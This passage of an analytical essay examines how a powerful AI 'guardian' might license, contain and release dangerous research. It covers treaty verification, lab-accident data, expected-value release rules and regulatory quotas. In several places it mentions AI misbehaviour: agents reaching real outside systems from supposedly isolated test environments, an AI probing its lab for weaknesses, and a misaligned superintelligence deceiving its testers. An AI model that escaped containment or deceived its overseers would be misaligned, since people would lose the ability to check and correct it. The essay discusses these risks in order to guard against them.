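| Check how known chips are used | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what AI systems are asked to do | Covers only chips that inspectors have found |
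| Stop dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading | 3 | Security for algorithms and for AI that can do research | Delays secret projects without showing that none exist |

Advance registration is the mechanism closest to a guardian's licence. Researchers would submit their plans, and the authorities would check them for anything that broke the rules. Scher thinks this would mostly prevent people from doing banned research by accident. It would also make excuses harder, because a group caught doing banned work would either have permission granted by mistake or have plainly evaded the system. But a dishonest group wouldn't register, and Scher points out that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, so even a complete and honest plan might not reveal the danger.

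How easily a guardian could catch such a group depends on how much equipment the work requires. Peter Barnett, who also helped write the treaty, investigated this for AI in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 innovations that went into training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing the original researchers used for each and how powerful their hardware was. About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. The team that invented the transformer used a single machine with eight much older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

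Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. The draft treaty would let people keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. So groups with hardware the treaty permits could have produced roughly half of the innovations in Barnett's list.

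Barnett's figures may understate how hard secret research would be. He counted only reported experiments, so he missed failures and often the larger tests that showed an idea would work at full scale. The hardware used to develop new innovations has also roughly doubled in power each year. If that trend continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide. But researchers with few chips would learn to use them sparingly. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

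A guardian that watched only large computers would therefore tend to miss the invention of a new method but detect its use. Scher suggests reviewing every training run on large monitored clusters for methods that nobody has approved. A secret group could still discover a good method on a few chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and reviewers would notice the unfamiliar code there. This works as long as the last step needs big equipment, as uranium enrichment does for nuclear weapons. Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery needs no such equipment, so a guardian would have to watch people instead.

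Watching AI researchers is more practical than it sounds, at least for now. Scher puts the number who matter to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands. He guesses that criminalising the research would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If the number of researchers fell in proportion, hundreds might still continue. Monitoring would also become harder if AI systems learned to do the research themselves, since a secret project would then need only chips and a copy of the AI.

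The number of these groups a guardian could safely miss depends on what they might make. Bostrom imagines a biological agent that a team of five semi-skilled people could produce in a year and that could kill billions after a single release, so missing even one team could be catastrophic. The draft treaty would allow at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, and each would need the agreement of the whole executive council. A guardian would presumably accept no such restrictions, because they would make it too easy to miss a team like that.

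### Confining organisms, machines and ideas

Licensed research has to stay contained. A virus or a robot has a physical location, so a guardian can put walls and alarms around it and destroy it if something goes wrong. Ideas are harder to contain because anyone who understands one can take it elsewhere. Scher observes that the secrets behind AI algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect. Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best, since someone else can make the same discovery.

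Licensing can itself reveal dangerous ideas. When the guardian refuses a proposal, the applicant learns that it considers the proposal dangerous. An applicant could submit 20 slightly different proposals and note which ones the guardian refused. Each answer could cut the remaining possibilities in half, so 20 answers could in principle pick out one possibility from about a million. The guardian might refuse some harmless proposals as decoys, or limit how often people could apply, but both would hold back useful research. The draft treaty has a version of this problem, since its officials would answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies. That may do little harm in a field where most people already know which methods matter, but it would be reckless if the dangerous step were still secret.

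There is much better evidence about how well people confine organisms. Canada is one of the few countries with a national system devoted to tracking laboratory exposures to pathogens and toxins. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed incidents in 2024, or about one for every 15 licences (67.5 per 1,000). They affected 132 people, and three involved a confirmed or suspected infection. Laboratories blamed human factors, such as a lapse of concentration or a shortcut, in 62 per cent of cases.

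Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, analysed 1,058 people affected by such incidents between 2016 and 2024, and found that only 36 of them, or 3.4 per cent, became infected. Nobody knew how the pathogen had reached 11 of the 36, nearly a third, compared with a tenth of the people who escaped infection. The infected people were also much more likely to see a doctor more than a week after the exposure. This is worrying because some of them may not have known they had been exposed until they felt sick, and by then they could have carried a contagious pathogen out of the building.

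More than half of the people affected in these figures were in hospitals, and three quarters were doing routine microbiology, so the figures don't directly give the risk at a laboratory that studies self-spreading viruses. The United States keeps separate records for especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates them, laboratories filed 215 reports of releases in 2023. None of these releases made anyone in the general public ill or spread into the surrounding community.

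Serious failures do happen, though. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* describes six escapes of the SARS virus from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China, four of them from the same laboratory. In 2009 an American researcher died of plague after being exposed at work, and doctors gave preventive drugs to 92 other people. In *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues found reports of 712 human infections worldwide between 2000 and 2024. The true number must be higher. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents, and *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds every existing list incomplete, partly because the underlying accounts are self-reported.

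This record is respectable for most pathogens, but it would be poor for research in which a single escape could end civilization, particularly if the research went on for a long time. Suppose each laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an escape each year. If 100 laboratories worked for 100 years, the chance of at least one escape would be about 63 per cent.

AI research poses an additional containment problem because a capable AI, unlike a virus, might look for weaknesses in the laboratory. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had reached real outside systems from test environments that the companies had thought were isolated. A guardian would be much better at building a sandbox than today's companies are, but the sandbox would also have to hold much stronger AI if people wanted to study it. Containment would then depend on how capable the guardian was relative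 to the AI inside.

### What would a more capable guardian fix?

A guardian could prevent many laboratory accidents by using robots for the riskiest work. It could test the remaining staff every day, so nobody would go home infected for a week without knowing. Some accidents would still happen, because equipment and written procedures can also be at fault. Canadian laboratories cited equipment in about a third of the 2024 incidents and problems with written procedures in 38 per cent, and the guardian would be responsible for both in its own laboratories.

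A guardian would also remove the pressure to hurry, which may be its greatest advantage. Bostrom imagines that the calculations before Trinity had shown a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. A guardian with no rivals could take the ten years. It could also stop anyone less careful from running the experiment in the meantime, which a single cautious laboratory can't do today.

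Taking more time does not help with a danger that nobody suspects. A guardian's analyses would presumably contain fewer flaws than those of human physicists, but the guardian would have to estimate how many fewer with the same mind that produced the analyses. It could have several copies of itself check each analysis, but the copies would likely share its blind spots. Small experiments would help it assess some dangers but mislead it about others. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important AI innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales, so a method that looks unremarkable in a small test could prove powerful in a large one.

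The guardian's best way to find out whether a line of research is dangerous might be to think it through to the end, faster than any human team could. But by then it would already have made the discovery, and it would have to decide what to do with the result instead of whether to allow the research.

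## How should a guardian decide what to release?

A guardian that has finished dangerous research can release the result at once, test it first, or withhold it for good. Suppose it has learned to design viruses that destroy tumours. Hospitals could save many patients with them, but someone might use the same method to design a virus that kills healthy people. Cancer patients will die while the guardian waits, and the danger may turn out not to be real.

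### A rule for a single result

A short calculation illustrates what the choice depends on. Its numbers are invented, and it is not from any published work. One unit stands for 1,000 lives.

- B is the total benefit if the guardian releases the result today and no catastrophe follows.
- b is the benefit that people lose for each year of delay.
- T is the number of years that testing takes.
- p is the chance that the result is catastrophic, meaning that its release would cause a disaster.
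- L is the loss in that disaster.
- s is the chance that testing detects the danger in a catastrophic result.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that a harmless result fails the test.

The three policies then have these expected values:

Release at once: (1 − p)B − pL

Test first: (1 − p)(1 − f)(B − bT) − p(1 − s)L

Withhold for good: 0

If the guardian tests first, people benefit only if the result is harmless and passes the test, and by then they have lost T years of benefit. A disaster happens only if the result is catastrophic and the test misses the danger. Withholding is worth 0 because it is the baseline for the other two options.

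Let B = 100, b = 5, T = 4, p = 0.01, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The treatment could save 100,000 lives and has a 1 per cent chance of leading to disaster. The best policy depends on how many people the disaster would kill.

| Policy | L = 5,000 (5 million deaths) | L = 100,000 (100 million deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 49 | −901 |
| Test first | 66.3 | −28.7 |
| Withhold for good | 0 | 0 |

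With 5 million lives at stake, testing is the best option. It delays the treatment and sometimes rejects a harmless one, but it reduces the expected loss from 50 units to 5. With 100 million lives at stake, testing reduces the expected loss from 1,000 units to 100, which is still more than the expected gain of 71.3 units. The guardian should then withhold the result unless its test detects more than about 93 per cent of real dangers.

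A test that missed one danger in ten would leave the value at −1, even if it took no time and never raised a false alarm. Adding a second test could help much more. If each test caught 90 per cent of dangers and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 99 per cent. Testing would then be worth about 54, even though the rate of false alarms would rise to 19 per cent. But if both tests missed the same dangers, as two copies of the guardian might, the second would only add false alarms.

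When the stakes are extreme, the quality of the guardian's test therefore determines whether it releases a result or in effect freezes it. If the disaster could kill all 8 billion people, the guardian could release the treatment only if its test missed fewer than about one danger in 1,100. A guardian with mediocre tests would withhold nearly everything with a small chance of ending the world, even if it strongly favored progress.

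### Waiting and looking again

A guardian can usually release a secret result later, although the rule treats withholding as permanent. It can't take back a result it has already released. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, a paper on AI that produces realistic fake video, sound and text, call this the access ratchet, meaning that once people have easy access to a technology, it is generally impossible to take it away.

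This makes waiting more valuable than the table shows. In the case with 100 million lives at stake, suppose the guardian has an even chance of inventing a test within four years that catches 99 per cent of dangers. If it succeeds, it can spend four more years testing the treatment, and the whole plan will be worth about 43. Otherwise, it can keep withholding the treatment. Waiting is therefore worth about 22 today, more than withholding the treatment permanently.

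Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out a similar policy for deciding when to launch a superintelligence. In one version of his model, the chance of catastrophe when the system first becomes available is unknown, and is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers then make the system safer, and test it each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

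Under the best plan in this model, the launch date depends on test results. The people in charge should launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that testing improves the expected outcome, sometimes because people can launch sooner and sometimes because they launch at a lower risk. He adds that tests are worth little if decision-makers will not act on the results.

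His imaginary tests are good at exposing terrible systems, but they usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. A guardian would need far more precision for the tumour viruses. A result that passes the 90 per cent test still has about a 1 in 890 chance of being catastrophic. With 100 million lives at stake, release is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 1 in 1,250.

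Waiting can also do harm, which a cautious guardian might ignore. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a world without superintelligence faces other dangers. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If the withheld result would protect against some other disaster, B may be as large as L, and excessive caution could kill as many people as recklessness.

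### One result changes the danger of another

The chance p depends on the state of the world as well as on the result itself. The scientist Michael Nielsen observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that fire is much easier to live with when people also have fire-resistant materials, firefighters and safety laws. Similarly, the tumour viruses would be less dangerous in a world that could detect and treat a new infection within days, and more dangerous in one where anyone could buy a machine to make viruses at home.

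The guardian therefore has to estimate p for the world that will exist after the release, including whatever people discover next. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "slow drip problem", in which research advances in such small steps that nobody can say which one crosses the line. A guardian that judged each step separately might approve them all and so release something it would have rejected as a whole.

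Small risks add up across unrelated results, as they do across laboratories. If the guardian released 100 results, each with the 1 in 890 chance of disaster that remains after testing, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 11 per cent. With 5 million lives at stake each time, the rule would approve all of these releases. That might be reasonable if people could recover from a disaster and keep the other 99 discoveries, but much less so if the disaster ended civilization, and with it the benefits of every earlier release. The loss from such a disaster grows as a civilization becomes richer and happier, so a successful guardian might have to become stricter over time.

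A better approach would be to limit the total risk from all releases and, within that limit, release the results with the largest benefits. The guardian might then release an excellent cancer treatment that carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, but not a slightly better paint that carried the same risk.

### Whose loss counts, and for how much?

A guardian might estimate p, s and f far better than any person could, but L depends partly on values. Bostrom's 2026 paper shows how much can follow from one choice. He counts only people who are alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if a superintelligence defeats ageing. Launching it immediately then increases their life expectancy whenever

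(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence could extend the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

Someone who also cares about future generations would find these limits unacceptable, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. Counting just 19 future people for every person alive would multiply the loss from extinction by 20, which is the difference between the two columns of the table. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he would not endorse the narrower view, all things considered.

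People also disagree about how much risk to accept. A sure gain of 50 and an even chance of gaining 100 have the same expected value. But as Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once. A guardian serving people who would refuse that toss would give extra weight to the worst outcomes and release less than the formulas recommend.

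The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. In the tumour example, someone with months to live would be glad to skip the four years of testing. A healthy person on another continent would share the risk of a pandemic but might never need the treatment. If the viruses could harm only the patients who took them, the guardian could let volunteers decide for themselves, but volunteers can't consent for everyone else to a virus that might spread.

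The guardian could avoid some of these disputes by calculating each decision with several values of L. If a result passes even with the highest value that thoughtful people defend, the guardian can release it without settling who is right. In the remaining disputed cases, the guardian would be making a moral choice for everyone unless it let people decide.

### Protection before threat

The guardian can often do better by changing the order in which it releases results. This is the idea behind differential technological development, which Bostrom thinks makes sense even if people will eventually develop every technology they can. Ideally, each protection should arrive before the threat it counters, or as soon as possible afterward if that is impossible.

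In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on using this principle against global risks, Anders Sandberg imagines that people had invented vaccines before long sea voyages. They could then have prevented the massive epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Quantum computers may one day break nearly all of today's encryption, so engineers are now trying to put new encryption in place first.

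Sandberg describes three kinds of technology that can make another one safer:

- *Safety technologies* change the dangerous technology itself. An example is the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The guardian might similarly design its tumour viruses to need a chemical found only in hospitals.
- *Defensive technologies* leave the dangerous technology alone but reduce the harm it does, as seat belts do for cars. For the viruses, this might be a drug that stops any virus of the same family.
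- *Substitutes* provide the same benefit with less danger. Sandberg suggests that vaccines delivered without a virus could replace self-spreading ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, point to low-emission energy as evidence that the timing of technologies can help prevent a harm.

The example shows how much a defence could be worth. Suppose a broad antiviral drug would reduce the deaths in a disaster from 100 million to 5 million. The guardian should withhold the tumour viruses if the drug doesn't exist, but once it does, testing and then releasing them is worth 66.3. Even if the guardian had to wait four years for the drug before starting its four years of tests, the plan would be worth about 48.

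The guardian would have to make sure that people had the protection, not just publish it, because an antiviral drug that existed only in a journal article would do little good. Even an available protection can be neglected. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the locks on nuclear weapons, was slow to install them, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

A guardian would have an advantage over ordinary markets in providing protection. Nielsen argues that markets undersupply many kinds of safety because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. A guardian could develop the protection itself or pay others to do it. It could also hold back the threat in the meantime, which a charity that funds vaccines can't do.

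Bostrom warns that this principle does not solve vulnerabilities that last a long time, where protection is much harder to develop than the danger, or where attackers keep the advantage even with the best possible technology. If no drug could ever stop viruses made by the new method, "protection first" would mean withholding the method forever, unless the guardian's own policing counted as the protection. People would then be safe only while the policing worked.

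The guardian also has to know which technologies are protective. Hiram Maxim thought his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet officials let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg concludes that such judgements are often unreliable but not hopeless. They are easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. By this standard, the guardian could easily see the danger in a more infectious virus but would have much more trouble judging a new branch of mathematics.

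### Four forms of release

A guardian can release a discovery in several forms. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) treats openness as a continuum and mentions controlled access as one option between open and closed research, in which developers check who their users are and make them agree to specific terms. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish between what developers release, when they release it, and who gets it. For a guardian, the most important choice is how much of a discovery people receive.

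| Form | Tumour viruses | Who could misuse it | Can the guardian withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Hospitals get finished doses | Anyone able to copy or alter a dose | Partly; it can recall doses but not copies |
| Supervised service | Patients get treatment in the guardian's clinics | Very few people, unless someone smuggles a virus out | Yes, by closing the clinics |
| Method | Biologists get laboratory instructions | Anyone with a suitable laboratory | No |
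| Full theory | Everyone learns how to make a virus attack some cells and spare others | Anyone who can work out a method, perhaps for a new purpose | No |

A supervised service can make an otherwise unacceptable release worthwhile. Suppose that offering the treatment only in the guardian's clinics would bring 60 units of benefit instead of 100, because many patients live too far away and scientists learn nothing, but would reduce the chance of disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000. With 100 million lives at stake, opening the clinics at once would be worth about 10 units. Testing first would be worth about 38, if the yearly loss from delay fell in proportion to the benefit. The full release had a negative value under either policy.

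The missing 40 units matter for stagnation because scientists need the method or the theory to make the next discovery themselves. If a guardian released only products and services, medicine might improve every year while human science made no progress.

However, more knowledge is not always more dangerous. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish a product hazard, which people with little skill can exploit, from a data hazard, which requires some expertise. For example, researchers could generate fairly realistic faces for over a year before websites let people without technical skill do so. A theory that only a few hundred experts can apply may be safer than a product that anyone can turn into a weapon if the guardian mostly fears angry amateurs, but the theory is more dangerous if the guardian fears a hostile government with good laboratories.

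Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe an attention hazard, where the dangerous information is that something is possible. In Nielsen's example, Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read this and worked out a design. No form of release removes this hazard completely, because people who see tumours disappear in the guardian's clinics will know that the method exists. The guardian could disguise the treatment as an ordinary drug, but then it would be lying to its patients.

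### Who has to prove what?

If the guardian knew every number in the formulas, it could choose the policy with the highest value. In practice it will sometimes have little idea what p is, and people outside will have even less. It then needs a default that puts the burden of proof on either release or restriction. It can withhold each result until there is good evidence of safety, or release each result unless there is good evidence of danger.

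In human science, the burden of justification mostly falls on those who want to restrict research. For most of his life, Nielsen held that we should pursue science aggressively and limit only obviously harmful applications. Under that principle, governments may ban asbestos or leaded petrol, but not the basic research behind them. He has begun to doubt that the principle should hold forever, because he takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously. He wants a replacement that would preserve most of the benefits of science and a liberal society, but does not claim to have found one.

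In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) find both defaults in the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. Under one principle, AI research should remain open to everyone. Another accepts restrictions when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety. Requiring misuse to be very likely is much too demanding when the danger is a catastrophe. The tumour viruses have only a 1 per cent chance of leading to disaster, so this principle would not justify withholding them even with 100 million lives at stake.

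Placing the burden of proof on release protects against this mistake, but no test can prove that a result is perfectly safe. If the guardian demanded certainty, it would never release anything with a conceivable danger. It needs a standard of proof that gets stricter as the possible loss grows. After four years of testing, the tumour viruses would be worth releasing if the remaining chance of disaster was below about 1 in 64 with 5 million lives at stake, or about 1 in 1,250 with 100 million.

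The guardian's monopoly is a reason to worry about wrongful restriction. Sandberg discusses the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many people can each take an action that affects everyone. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly publishing a dangerous result, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 per cent. A guardian with the same error rate and sole control over publication would do so only 10 per cent of the time. But if each laboratory has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly withholding a beneficial result, all ten would withhold it only once in 10 billion cases. A guardian with that error rate would withhold it one time in ten, and nobody else could publish it.

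Whittlestone and Ovadya raise the related concern that secrecy in AI could give a few rich groups and countries too much power. They suggest established procedures for publication decisions, so that laboratories can't use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. A guardian could have similar procedures, such as review by a human panel that hears its reasons in private and can make it reconsider.

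The burden of proof should depend on the worst plausible outcome. If people could recover from the harm, they could withdraw the product and learn from the mistake, so the guardian should have to justify any restriction. If they could not recover, release should require strong evidence of safety. The guardian should still have to review each refusal at fixed intervals and show that the danger remains. Otherwise it could block a release indefinitely by never looking for evidence of safety.

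## How fast could limits on research be raised?

If a guardian decides that one of its limits is too strict, it could remove the limit at once, or raise it a little, watch what happens and raise it again. Raising the limit in steps is safer only if the early steps reveal the dangers of the later ones.

### What staged trials can show

Imagine that the guardian treats n patients with its tumour viruses, and that none of them infects anyone else. If each patient independently has a chance p of doing so, the chance of a clean trial is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still has a 5 per cent chance of producing such a trial is the solution of

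(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the guardian can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Treating 300 patients without a failure puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 100, and treating 3,000 puts it at 1 in 1,000. To get the limit down to one in a million, the guardian would need about three million patients.

Even a failure rate of one in a million would mean 100 failures among 100 million patients. After n cases without a failure, a failure rate at the limit of 3/n would produce an average of 3m/n failures among the next m patients. If a guardian then treats as many patients again, it should be prepared for about three failures, and if it treats ten times as many, it should be prepared for about 30. That may be acceptable if each failure gives one patient a fever, but not if a failure causes a pandemic.

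The rule also assumes that failures are independent and show up during the trial. If the virus takes six years to become dangerous, a two-year trial will miss the danger however many people take part.

Staging works well for harms that grow in proportion to exposure. If a treatment damages the heart of one patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. About three people will suffer, and the guardian can stop the treatment before it harms thousands.

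Other harms grow faster than exposure. Suppose the danger arises only when viruses from two different patients meet and combine. There are about 500,000 pairs among 1,000 patients and about 500 billion among a million, so 1,000 times as many patients would create a million times as many opportunities. Some harms appear only above a threshold. An infection keeps spreading only if each case causes more than one new case on average. Small trials below that threshold could all be clean without showing what happens above it. The guardian would do better to measure how many people each carrier infects, and stop while the number was still well below one.

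If a harm can happen only once, its risk can't be estimated from how often it has happened before. Before the Trinity test, nobody could have checked by experiment whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere without risking the only one we have. Superintelligence may be similar, even though people can test an AI many times before they launch it. The mathematician Olle Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment or its intelligence. It could then pass a thousand tests by deceiving the testers each time. For dangers like these, the guardian needs to know why the technology is safe, because a record of safe use isn't enough evidence.

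### A developer who knows more than the regulator

Governments often have to set limits on a technology that its developers understand better than regulators do. *Robust Technology Regulation*, by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), works out what a regulator should do in that position.

In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of the chance that it is beneficial. The developer privately learns more as the research advances. For any given estimate, it wants to take the research at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because other people would bear some of the harm. The model also treats research as irreversible.

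The regulator does not know what, if anything, the developer will learn, or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that gives the regulator the highest payoff in the worst case. They prove that a simple rule achieves this. The developer pays a fixed fee to take part and no tax on additional research, but it may not exceed a hard quota on research.

Let U(μ, l) be the developer's expected payoff, and V(μ, l) the regulator's, if research stops at level l and the chance that the technology is beneficial is μ. With a starting estimate of μ₀, the quota L* is the level l that maximizes

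U(μ₀, l) − U(μ₀, 0) + V(μ₀, l)

and the fee is U(μ₀, L*) − U(μ₀, 0). This is everything the developer would expect to gain by going to the quota without learning anything on the way.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Each unit of research gains the developer 1 if the technology is beneficial and costs it 1 if the technology is harmful. The regulator's payoff is the same, except that a harmful technology also does damage of 0.3l² to everyone else. Both start out 80 per cent sure that the technology is beneficial. Their expected payoffs are then

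Developer: 0.6l

Regulator: 0.6l − 0.06l²

The developer expects to gain from every extra unit, so without rules or bad news it would never stop. The regulator's payoff peaks at 5 units, falls to zero at 10, and is −540 at 100. If the regulator values revenue as much as its other gains and losses, the best quota is 10 and the fee is 6. A regulator that puts no value on revenue, as a guardian might, would set the quota at 5.

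The fee never deters the developer, which would pay it even if it expected to learn nothing, and a chance to learn only makes the project more attractive. Additional research is not taxed, so the developer is free to react to bad news. Because the developer is bolder than the regulator, the regulator would also want to stop whenever the developer does. A charge partway through could make the developer give up when the regulator would prefer it to continue.

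The proof uses the case where the developer learns nothing as a benchmark. No rule can guarantee the regulator more than it delivers in that case, because the developer may in fact learn nothing. Under the fee and quota, learning cannot hurt the regulator. Either the developer stops early, when the regulator would also want to stop, or it reaches the quota, as it would have without learning.

### Weak optimism

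The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, when the developer is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would stop. In the example, suppose that a harmful technology has an even chance of causing a visible disaster before research reaches 30 units. If research reaches 30 units without a disaster, the chance that the technology is beneficial rises from 80 per cent to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent. The developer is now more confident, but a regulator with the same estimate would want research limited to about 12 units.

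This kind of learning is natural when harms are rare and enormous, as with pandemics or financial crashes, because each year without one is slight evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that it is also the worst kind for many rules without a hard quota. The developer becomes less likely to be continuing by mistake, but the damage from a mistake can grow faster than its probability falls. In one of their examples, where both sides are risk-averse, the regulator's possible losses are unlimited if it is more than twice as risk-averse as the developer. A constant tax on each unit does not solve this, because a developer with slightly better news will pay it and continue. A tax that rises steeply enough can work, and a hard quota is the extreme case of such a tax.

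The regulator also cannot improve its guarantee by asking the developer for reports, since in the worst case the developer has learned nothing to report. Regulators could instead make developers pay for harm afterwards. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite one such proposal, from Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), and accept that liability would reduce the conflict of interest. They doubt that it would end the conflict, because a firm can pay only a limited amount. A disaster that killed millions of people, for example, would do more harm than any firm could pay for.

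They compare their rule to a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms try out new products without immediately facing all the usual rules. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology. The name is a little misleading, because real customers often take part and the effects of a failure may spread beyond the trial.

A fixed quota stops even a developer with excellent evidence of safety, because the regulator can't tell strong optimism from weak. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that holding up progress forever would be "a different kind of tragedy". They find that when the regulator learns too, the best guarantee comes from an adaptive quota, which changes only with the regulator's own beliefs, not with the developer's growing confidence.

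In the example, a regulator that cared nothing about revenue would want research to stop at these levels:

| Chance that the technology is beneficial | Preferred limit on research |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 13 |
| 95% | 30 |
| 99% | 163 |

The table assumes that the regulator expects to learn nothing more. If it would learn enough from another step to justify the risk, it could allow that step earlier. With these payoffs, the last few percentage points of confidence raise the limit most, with an increase from 95 to 99 per cent raising it more than fivefold. Bad news should lower the limit, but this only prevents further steps, because completed research can't be undone.

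### When the guardian knows more than the researchers

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the developer knows everything the regulator knows, and possibly more. But a guardian would usually know at least as much as the developer. It could see which researchers had good grounds for optimism and let them continue, so it would have less need for a single quota that stopped everyone. Its limits could therefore rise faster than a human regulator's.

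However, the guardian could no longer rely on researchers to stop on their own. In the model, a developer that gets bad news stops when continuing is no longer in its own interest. Researchers who know less than the guardian may continue towards a danger that only the guardian has seen. The guardian would then have to warn them or lower the limit, and either would reveal that something dangerous lay ahead, much as a refused licence does. It could hide the reason by changing its limits only on fixed dates, but it would then react more slowly to danger.

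Researchers might still learn some things before the guardian did. A biologist might see an odd result and keep quiet for fear that the guardian would close her field. She would then have private information, like Koh and Sanguanmoo's developer, and a hard quota would again be useful. The guardian could reduce the problem by watching experiments directly and rewarding people who reported bad news.

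The model applies differently if the guardian does the dangerous research itself or, like the night watchman, raises a ceiling as its own abilities grow. The guardian is then the developer, and people are the regulator that knows less. Koh and Sanguanmoo's reasoning implies that people should set the guardian a hard quota and raise it only on evidence they can check. A century without a disaster might justify only weak optimism. If the guardian wants exactly what people want, the quota only holds back useful research. But people could be wrong about that, so they would still need the quota, and they could enforce it only if the guardian let them.

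### Learning by waiting and learning by use

How fast a limit should rise also depends on what people have to do to learn about the risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that could make many industries more productive but could also be misused. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, and the best path of adoption is gradual and typically convex, meaning it starts slowly and speeds up. For the tumour viruses, such a path might cover 1 per cent of hospitals in the first year, 3 in the second, 10 in the third and 30 in the fourth.

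Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the damage it could do is large and proportional to its productivity. Rapid improvement then raises the harm from a mistake along with the benefits, so there is more reason to learn first. The 2023 version of their paper stated this result without the condition that the damage be large, and described the best adoption path simply as convex, meaning slow at first and then faster. A guardian should therefore treat a slow start as a good default with exceptions.

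Without regulation, firms that don't bear all the damage a technology causes will adopt it at the wrong pace. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every industry helps but generally doesn't achieve the best result. A guardian could set a separate pace for each use, allowing AI into film-making quickly and into the control of power stations slowly.

Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that learning in this model does not depend on anyone's decisions, so society learns about the risks even while it delays adoption. They describe later work by Gans in which society learns only if it adopts the technology. Under that assumption, a guardian that delayed until it knew more would delay forever, because waiting produces no information.

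By the 3/n rule, if the guardian treated 1,000 new patients every year, it would need 3,000 years to establish that the failure rate was below one in a million. If it started with 1,000 and doubled the number each year, it would get there in the twelfth year. This path is also convex, because the guardian limits the damage by keeping trials small while it knows little, then expands them to learn more once the worst possibilities have become unlikely. It would still have to accept the chance of about three failures at each doubling.

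Which assumption is right depends on the danger. A guardian might learn from simulations or a sandbox how the viruses affect human cells. It would have more trouble predicting what criminals would do with them, and might find out only by releasing the viruses. In a commentary on AI, Gans recommends research that identifies bad consequences as soon as they appear, and ways to make adoption more reversible. Releasing tumour viruses would be more reversible if they needed a special chemical, since the guardian could end the trial by cutting off the supply.

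### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

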